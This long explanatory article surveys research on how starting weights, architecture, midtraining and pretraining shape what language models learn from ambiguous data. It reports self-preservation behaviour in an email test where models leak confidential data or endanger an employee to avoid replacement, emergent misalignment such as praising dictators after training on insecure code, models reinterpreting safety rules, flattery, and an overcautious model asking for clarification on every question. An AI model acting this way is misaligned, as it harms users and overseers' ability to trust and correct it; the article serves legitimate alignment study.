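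Whether the LSTM's bias counts as a prior depends partly on the definition of "prior". The starting weights were an inductive bias either way, because networks with different starting weights learned different things from the same examples. The overfitting is a more serious objection, because it suggests the bias may not last. In the one-weight example, each step halves the effect of the starting value, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps.

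However, ambiguous data can preserve the effect of the starting weights. Suppose a network scores a product by adding one weight if it is cheap and another if it is local. Every training product is either both or neither, and the correct score for those that are both is 1. If the weights start at 0.8 for "cheap" and 0 for "local", the total is 0.2 too low. Training raises both weights equally, because the two features always occur together, and they end at 0.9 and 0.1. The error is now zero, so further training on these products changes nothing. The network will score a cheap import at 0.9 and an expensive local product at 0.1. If the starting weights had been swapped, it would have scored the local product higher.

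Large networks are more complicated than this example. Developers also often add a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero, which would gradually even out the two weights here. But the example shows that more training doesn't necessarily erase a bias in the starting weights if all the training data are consistent with that bias.

### Four architectures, three tasks

Bencomo and colleagues tested whether different architectures could acquire the same bias. They meta-trained 430 networks of four kinds: convolutional networks, LSTMs, Transformers and multilayer perceptrons. In a multilayer perceptron, the plainest of these designs, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Their method tuned the size and direction of the training steps as well as the starting weights, so the results aren't due to the starting weights alone.

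For the first task, they followed a procedure from Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*. The networks had to learn concepts such as "red and small" from labelled examples. There were only sixteen possible objects, which differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and the networks received them either as pictures or as strings of four 0s and 1s. Five different examples leave eleven objects unlabelled, so 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways of sorting the objects still fit. The table shows the lowest and highest average accuracy among the seven combinations of architecture and input format:

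| Labelled examples | Random start, 200 training steps | Meta-learned, one training step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.5% to 73.4% | 82.3% to 85.8% |
| 10 | 77.5% to 85.9% | 93.5% to 94.7% |
| 15 | 85.9% to 90.8% | 95.5% to 96.5% |

Meta-learning improved every combination and removed most of the differences between them. With ten examples, the gap between the best and worst fell from about 8 points to about 1.

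The conditions were ideal because the test concepts came from the same source as the meta-training concepts. On average, no learner can beat a Bayesian learner whose prior matches that source exactly. Networks that come close to this limit must therefore have similar scores, whatever their architecture. Two networks with the same score could still classify particular objects differently.

In the second task, the networks had to find the remainder after division by an unknown number. If the number is 7, for example, 23 gives 2. When meta-training used odd divisors and the test used even ones, the meta-learned networks' mean squared error after twenty examples was between 0.9 and 2.5. For networks with random starting weights, it was between 5 and 35 after ten training steps. Some differences between architectures remained, and LSTMs usually did best.

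When meta-training used divisors up to 20 and the test used 21 to 40, every architecture failed, with errors above 50. After twenty examples, all seven meta-learned combinations did worse than their randomly started counterparts did after ten steps. One LSTM kept producing curves like those for the smaller divisors, even though its examples clearly indicated a different one. Like the one-weight network that starts at 10 when the best value is −10, it started too far from the best solution. More training might have corrected this, since the meta-learned networks took only one step on each new task.

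The third task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The networks saw five examples of each of twenty characters and then had to recognise new ones, so guessing would score 5%. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained some networks on all 30 training alphabets and others on narrower groups, including one of only ancient alphabets:

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned on all alphabets | Meta-learned on ancient alphabets |
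|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning with all the alphabets brought the Transformer almost level with the convolutional network. With only the ancient alphabets, the Transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network lost 5. A convolutional network treats a stroke the same way wherever it appears, so it doesn't have to learn to do this from earlier tasks. LSTMs did badly throughout.

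Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except when a network has to generalise far beyond its earlier tasks. That exception could matter for values, which have to carry over to new situations. Meta-learning also differs from pretraining because it searches for weights that make later learning easy, while pretraining only improves performance on the pretraining text. These experiments therefore show how much bias starting weights can hold, but they don't measure the bias in a language model's starting weights.

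### Changing one function inside the network

Adding a stack to a network changed which grammatical rule it learned. A much smaller change to the architecture, such as a different activation function, can also determine how a network resolves ambiguity. An activation function turns the total of a neuron's inputs into its output. The most familiar one, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

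Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used a form of meta-learning to find new activation functions. They repeatedly trained networks from new random weights and adjusted the function's shape to improve the networks' performance on examples not used to train them. For sorting images into categories, the search often found functions very similar to those researchers already use. For tables of data and for predicting numbers, it found irregular functions that helped networks learn more complex patterns.

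In one experiment, each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either was enough to identify the correct label. Networks with the ReLU activation function relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance on test pictures where only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues then made two new activation functions, tuning one on pictures where only the photograph was informative and the other on pictures where only the digit was. Networks trained on the original pictures with either function relied more on the part that function had been tuned for.

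So changing the architecture alone changed which feature the networks used. But Teney and colleagues had used disambiguating examples to design the functions, so the information about which feature to prefer still came from data. It reached the new networks through their architecture instead of their weights or training pictures.

In their answers to reviewers, Teney and colleagues argue that starting weights can lose their effect during long fine-tuning, while activation functions keep theirs. This makes sense, because training changes the weights but not the activation function. But they didn't measure this, and in their own experiment, networks trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the simpler feature, whatever their activation function. Starting weights can also keep their effect when the data are ambiguous, as the cheap-or-local network shows.

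The same approach works in small language models. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 6,000 Transformers, with 40 to 120 million weights each, on seven datasets of prose, code and mathematics. They tuned two functions on one dataset, then trained new models that used these functions. Although the functions took only 128 numbers to describe, they improved learning on every dataset when the new models were trained on the same data used for tuning. Functions tuned on prose usually helped with code too, but those tuned on mathematics made models worse than standard Transformers at both prose and code.

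Training the whole network removed most of the tuned functions' advantage in accuracy. When Teney and colleagues froze most of a four-layer network at its random starting weights, the tuned functions raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 22.3% to 39.5%. When they trained all the weights, the functions raised it only from 86.2% to 87.0%. They measured loss and accuracy, not values, and did not settle whether the benefits persist in larger models. They note that the leading language models have very similar architectures, so architecture might explain little of the difference between those models even if it could have a large effect in principle.

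### The effect of chance

Random starting weights also bias what a model learns, although nobody chooses that bias. They sometimes led LSTMs of the same design to learn different grammatical rules. Chance also produced differences in generalisation among McCoy, Min and Linzen's BERT models and among Yang and Park's small networks.

This variation makes it hard to compare architectures. Suppose one architecture learns "prefers cheap" in 70% of training runs and another does so in 50%. A researcher who trains each once will see no difference half the time and a difference in the wrong direction 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 93 runs of each. That is practical for small networks but far too expensive for the largest language models.

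To test directly how architecture affects moral judgements, researchers could train several architectures on the same text, repeat each run with different random starting weights, and compare the models' answers to cases that the text leaves open. Comparing released models is a poor substitute because their developers also use different training data. Researchers could start with less compute by training multilayer perceptrons and Transformers in Brown and Young's maze, which would show whether the agents' preference for shape over colour depends on convolution.

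## Which values does a language model take from ambiguous fine-tuning?

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, but many can change a model before fine-tuning it. Li and colleagues did this through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on documents. They midtrained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents discussing a different Model Spec, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Both specs contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordable things and the other by a liking for American culture. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both copies on identical chat transcripts about cheese.

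Cream cheese is both the cheaper choice and the more American one, so the transcripts were as ambiguous as the shopper's purchases. Yet the two copies ended up with different values. The copy given the affordability documents preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the one given the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Other copies learned from the documents and had general training in following instructions, but never saw the cheese transcripts. They showed the intended values less strongly in new areas. This is a little surprising, because the transcripts fit both values equally well and so shouldn't strengthen either. One explanation is that the documents left open whether the model itself behaves like the model they describe, and the transcripts are evidence about whether it does.

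The documents spelled out each value at length. The experiment therefore shows that earlier training can settle an ambiguity, but it does not show which value Llama would have learned without the documents.

### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their test, a model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained nothing like this, only single questions with answers that followed the spec. The table shows how often two models took a harmful action:

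| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining helped most when fine-tuning data were scarce, as expected if it acts as a prior. When the fine-tuning examples contained no written reasoning, midtraining reduced the number needed for a comparable result by a factor of about 40 for Qwen2.5 and about 60 for Qwen3. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions even without midtraining.

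These results are less surprising than those of the cheese experiment, because the spec directly addressed the motive that the test provokes. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The models had also been trained as assistants already, whereas the cheese experiment began with a base model. In an online discussion, one reader argued that this order matters because a model that already has an identity might conclude only that its developers want to see certain behaviour, and play along. Li and colleagues replied that midtraining normally comes before chat training, and that they had changed the order to see whether midtraining could improve models already in use.

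A spec can also list rules without giving reasons, which leaves the purpose of each rule ambiguous. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided each rule into many detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful behaviour in the email test. Explanations did more than subrules to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

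Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on chats improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, and midtraining improved it on most of them. But the team spent many weeks on midtraining without success, and early versions often damaged the model's abilities. Midtrained models could name the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

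One of the team's failures is a small example of ambiguous fine-tuning. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, so they trained it on examples in which it did. Gemini then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The examples fitted both "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask", and Gemini learned the second. The team suspects that, in general, too many examples of "if X then Y" teach a model to do Y everywhere.

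### Bad code, bad everything

The same kind of overgeneralisation can produce values that no developer intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

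The examples fit both a narrow value, "write insecure code", and a general one, "harm the people who ask for help". To distinguish the two, Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a computer security course. Writing insecure code then helps the person who asked for it, so the general value no longer fits. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared in models fine-tuned on this version.

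Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were then misaligned. Versions fine-tuned on good answers from the same fields almost never gave misaligned answers. Other researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on unpopular tastes in art and music, which harm nobody.

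Some of the findings are fragile. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on a model with 14 billion weights, training on educational code produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than training on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). A difference in the expected direction appeared only in a finer measure, how much the first training step changed the probability of misaligned answers, and it was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets shared.

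Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar problem when they tried to reverse misalignment. They trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. Just 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the bad training resumed. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. The apparent realignment had depended partly on answer length, which has nothing to do with values.

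### Is the general solution cheaper?

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a network has to change less to become bad in general than to become bad in only one field. Suppose a model's tendency to give a bad answer is 3*g* + *m* on medical questions and 3*g* on all others. The weight *g* controls a general recklessness, and its factor of 3 reflects how strongly the model already represents that trait. The weight *m* affects only medical questions. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises the tendency on medical questions to 1.

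| Solution | *g* | *m* | Tendency on medical questions | Tendency on other questions | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Found by ordinary training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

Ordinary training moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so it moves *g* three times as far as *m*. The model becomes almost as reckless about everything else as it is about medicine, even though every training example was medical. If the developers penalize any change in the model's answers to other questions, training has to leave *g* at zero and learn the narrow solution, which requires a change about three times as large.

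Real networks seem to behave somewhat like this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who compared the two solutions by efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights reaches a low loss, as in the table, and stable if small disturbances to the weights barely raise the loss, as at the bottom of a broad basin. Soligo and colleagues could still train the narrow solution by adding a penalty of the kind just described.

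Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying the learning schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size after it had fallen, which might move a network from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run that had learned the bad advice better also behaved better on other questions.

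With only 24 test questions, some pairs differed by 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was between about 1.5 and 4 points, so most of the earlier gap was probably noise. No schedule produced a clearly narrower solution that fit the data equally well. The test covered one model and one set of bad advice, and none of the schedules included anything to favor the narrow solution.

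Regularisation, the usual way to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, doesn't help much either. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or on flattery and measured how far the behaviour spread to other topics. They varied the training time, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the number of weights that training could adjust. These choices mostly affected how well a model learned the bad behaviour on the training topic. Whatever the settings, the rate of unsafe answers on that topic predicted the rate on another topic fairly well.

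Nadaf found that the loss curved upwards about seven times as sharply along directions associated with a bad character as along random ones. This counts against a different version of the idea, in which the bad character lies along a flat valley in the loss, so that training can move towards it without raising the loss. It doesn't count against an explanation based on efficiency, because a small step in a steep direction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

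### Characters learned from books and the web

The factor of 3 in the example probably comes from pretraining. To predict what people write, a model has to distinguish a careful doctor from a quack, or a hero from a villain. Fine-tuning on bad advice could then be evidence about what kind of character is speaking. If the model infers that the character is a villain, it will behave badly on most subjects, as villains usually do.

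Nadaf looked for such a character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the words of the response were identical, any difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences pointed in similar directions in four unrelated fields, with an overlap 657 times as large as random directions would have. Nadaf then removed or added these directions:

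| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| The same, with the character directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, with the character directions added | Up to 45.4% |

The last row shows that the untouched model could already behave this way. The removal is harder to interpret because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. It may have removed the ability to give bad advice at all, leaving nothing to generalise. Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Other parts of the network may also contribute, or removal may work less well after training than during it, and Nadaf's measurement doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Nadaf also started from a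 model that had already learned to be an assistant, so it remains unclear whether the character came from pretraining.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such characters back to text. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into thousands of separate features, to find features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One of these was associated with requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Strengthening it in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most. Many were about fictional villains, domination or manipulation. The pages came from a public collection because the models' training data are secret, so the search can't show which texts the models learned the features from.

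Fine-tuning on these pages didn't make the models coherently misaligned, even when Vetter and colleagues presented each page as the answer to a question. When they instead used new questions and answers that another language model wrote based on the pages, up to about 11% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the models stayed coherent. Questions and answers based on random web pages had a weaker effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role, and that web text may do this poorly because it doesn't look like an assistant's answer.

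Either the format or the machine-written style could have made the difference, but Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that the style isn't essential. They fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. The answers with the most negative votes produced broad misalignment, and those with the most positive votes did too, though to a lesser extent. A good chemistry answer is poor evidence that its writer is malicious, so part of the effect may simply be that further training weakens a model's earlier safety training.

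Models can pick up characters other than villains. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned to flatter users or to invent facts in one field did the same in others, such as health and car maintenance. These traits carried over more strongly than an evil character did. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a related finding by Tice and colleagues that pretraining on documents describing AI systems as aligned or misaligned made models more like the systems described.

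In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned models to answer "Name a bird species" with old names from the work of John James Audubon, the 19th-century naturalist. These data contain nothing harmful, and the rule "use old names for birds" would explain all of them. But GPT-4.1 took on a broad 19th-century persona, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026). The effect was much weaker in a model with publicly available weights and not significant in Qwen3-8B, so different models generalised differently from the same data. Perhaps GPT-4.1 had a richer representation of how people wrote in the 19th century, though the models also differ in size and in many other ways.

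If a model treats bad data as evidence about a character, the variety of the data should matter. Bad advice about money could come from someone who is reckless only about money, but bad advice in four fields suggests someone who is reckless in general. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single fields. The difference could easily be due to chance. A more sensitive measure based on probabilities showed a small extra effect from mixing fields.

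### Nearby questions

A third explanation is that training changes how a model responds to certain inputs, and the change carries over to other inputs that the model represents in a similar way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the cheese experiment, tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* on twelve combinations of six models and four harmful datasets. They used 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each question were from its average activations for the training data. After fine-tuning, another language model scored how evil the answers were.

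The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 (−1 would be perfect), compared with −0.07 for the same models without harmful fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate how predictable a single answer is, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions before calculating the correlation. They also reported the result from each network's best-performing layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

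Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a language model's activations before harmful fine-tuning, how harmful its answer to each question would be afterward. The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmfulness. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the assistant, so much of what determines where misalignment will appear seems to be in place before assistant training.

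Similarity also explains why the format of the data matters. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, and turned insecure code into advice about programming. Misalignment was considerably higher with the advice format, which resembles the test questions, than with the code format. Changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. The idea that the model infers a character from the content of the data doesn't easily account for this, because bad medical advice implies the same character whether or not it is written as code.

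The measure of similarity may partly reflect how open-ended a question is. For the three advice datasets, open-ended questions, such as requests for a recommendation, were closer to the training data than questions with one correct answer, and they also leave more room for evil answers. For insecure code, Li, Dai and colleagues found no such link between open-endedness and similarity, and distance from the training data still predicted evil answers.

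### Which results separate the explanations?

The explanation based on how far training must move the parameters is compatible with the one based on characters. In the example with *g* and *m*, the general solution needed only a small change because the model already had a strong representation of recklessness. If pretraining had left a weak one, with a factor of 0.1 instead of 3, ordinary training would have moved *m* ten times as far as *g*, and the tendency on other questions would have been about 0.01. Likewise, the size of the change can explain why training on old bird names brings out other 19th-century behavior only if pretraining has already linked the two.

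If a fine-tuned model generalizes by similarity, it should become less evil as questions get further from its training data, whereas a model that has taken on an evil character should be evil everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models were more evil on average. The fine-tuned models became clearly less evil with distance from the training data, but the instructed models showed no consistent decline. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona.

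This rules out an all-or-nothing switch, but not a character whose influence depends on the question. One would expect that pattern if the model had learned to associate the character with a certain kind of request. One would also expect mixed results from Vetter and colleagues' features, since different features produced different kinds of bad answer, from dreams of world domination to rigid rules about gender.

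The internal directions in which fine-tuning moves models also suggest that they don't learn a single villainous character common to all harmful data. Nadaf found that three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice had all moved in nearly the same direction. This similarity could reflect a shared character, but all three datasets consist of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues found a similarly high overlap between medical and financial advice, and none between medical advice and insecure code. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

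Similarity alone does not easily explain the cheese experiment. Both copies of Llama were trained on the same transcripts, and art and fashion are no closer to cheese for one copy than for the other unless midtraining changed how the model represents them. Midtraining may have brought cheap cheese and cheap art closer together, for instance. Measuring the distances after midtraining but before training on the cheese transcripts would settle whether they changed. An explanation based on character fits the result without assuming such a change, because the midtraining documents described a particular kind of model with particular reasons for its tastes.

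Mukherjee and colleagues found that the spread of unsafe behaviour to new topics depends on which layers of a model are trained. They converted each rate of unsafe behaviour to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. On this scale, the rate on a new topic rose in a straight line with the rate on the training topic, and models from different families fell on roughly the same line. The slope for questions about home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

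If models from both kinds of training gave unsafe answers to 16% of home-repair questions when their rate on medical questions was 50%, then at a medical rate of 98%, the home-repair rate would be 60% with the steeper slope and 40% with the shallower one. The slopes may differ because the last layers come too late to alter how the model represents the speaker, and can change only what it does with that representation. Consistent with this, all the features that Vetter and colleagues found to produce misalignment were in the middle layers. But flattery spread almost completely to new topics, whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

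## How long do tendencies from earlier training last?

A tendency from pretraining matters in a finished system only if it lasts through the later stages of training. One common stage relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to give better ones. Developers make a reward model by taking a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and training it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The scores should reflect what those people want, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the scores also depend on which language model the developers started from.

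### Love or freedom?

Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Six started from versions of Meta's Llama 3 and four from Google's Gemma 2. An earlier study had compared the same models by exhaustive token search. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up a language model's fixed vocabulary. In the search, researchers give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They can then find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without guessing which ones to try. One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based model gave its highest to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

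To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The possible answers came from a dictionary in which psychologists have sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. As answers to "the best thing", agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. The differences had Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

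The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing, whereas a reward model that simply gave high scores to the word "freedom" would have done so for both questions. A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, but only the difference for care words clearly reversed in the worst-thing question.

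Both groups, however, had more communion words (like "love") than agency words (like "freedom") among their ten top-scoring tokens, on average. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

### The reward that separates two language models

Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have caused some of the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the underlying language models, using a small Gemma and a small Llama. They found the same difference in the probabilities the two assigned to the dictionary's words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained ones.

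They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. When developers train a language model to earn a reward, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. If we leave out a constant for the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training a model π₁ on a reward *r* is a model π₂ that gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability

$$\pi_2(y|x) = \frac{\pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z_x}$$

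Here *Z* only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where *c(x)* is the same for every answer to a question. We can therefore take any two language models and work out which reward would turn one into the other, even if nobody ever trained them that way.

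In practice, the raw formula gives too much importance to answers that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. These invented figures show the effect:

| Answer | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | −0.44 |
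| Freedom | 5% | 40% | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| A stray symbol | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.000007 |

When they compared the small Gemma with the small Llama in this way, "Freedom" scored highest among the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three sizes of Gemma with seven Llama models. The gap generally grew with model size, so the difference in size among the ten reward models can't be the whole explanation.

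### How much preference data does it take?

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B to see how the difference changes during training, using the same comparisons and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families". It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through the run, after roughly 50,000 comparisons, and neither the remaining comparisons nor a full second pass through the data closed it.

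One likely reason is that the comparisons seldom depend on whether love is better than freedom. If people mostly choose answers for being accurate, clear or polite, two reward models can predict nearly all the choices and still disagree about love and freedom. The comparisons are then ambiguous data about which of the two to prefer, and training on them leaves the original preference largely in place, as in the cheap-or-local network.

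Runs with more comparisons ended with a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That number may not apply to other models. Reward models that started from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between Qwen and Llama remained after training on the largest dataset, of 106,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models, which other researchers built from Gemma and Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. But those researchers used a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and this may have preserved its tendencies too.

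Christian and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computing power. Training all the weights might have removed more of the difference.

### Inherited from what?

Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, pretraining data and tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The study shows that reward models inherit tendencies from their base models, but it can't show which of these differences produced them. Christian and colleagues emphasise the pretraining data. This is plausible because the data include text about love and freedom, but they did not vary the data while keeping the architecture fixed.

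A ranking of single words is also a limited measure of values. A reward model might rank "freedom" as the best thing in the world and still give a higher score to an answer that advises someone to stay near an ailing parent. Christian and colleagues point out that earlier searches for answers of up to nine tokens produced similar results. But even a nine-token answer about the best thing in the world is weak evidence of how a reward model would score a page of advice.

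Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern using a richer measure. Their test describes a speaker who has to comment on someone else's work, such as a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five. A blunt answer informs the friend and a flattering one pleases them. People who want to do both often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing". A standard model of polite speech gives each remark *u* a probability

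$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}]\big)$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with the reward split into three parts: how well the remark conveys the true rating, how good it makes the friend feel, and how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The ω's are the weights on these parts, and α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights that best explained a language model's choices, which is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

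They trained Qwen and Llama models of about the same size on two sets of comparisons, with two training methods, and measured the weights throughout. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected, a dataset that emphasised truthfulness led to more weight on information than one that emphasised harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with every dataset and method, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge.

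The one exception was the balance that speakers wanted to project. It ended up at about the same value in every combination when Murthy and colleagues used PPO, which trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model. With DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, the values stayed different. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which may be why their values converged. That reward model started from Llama 3, so if it had inherited tendencies from Llama, PPO could have passed some of them on to Qwen. Murthy and colleagues did not test this. Their two base models differ in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of architecture.

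### Documents about good and bad AI

A cleaner test keeps the architecture the same and changes only the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four such models, each with 6.9 billion weights, to find out whether pretraining on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly.

The first of the four models trained on ordinary web text, and the second trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, Tice and colleagues had language models write millions of news articles, stories, research papers and other documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

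The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. For instance, a model designing its own successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Tice and colleagues based their documents on 2,671 of the questions, which they had drawn from articles about AI safety, and kept back the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training:

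| Pretraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

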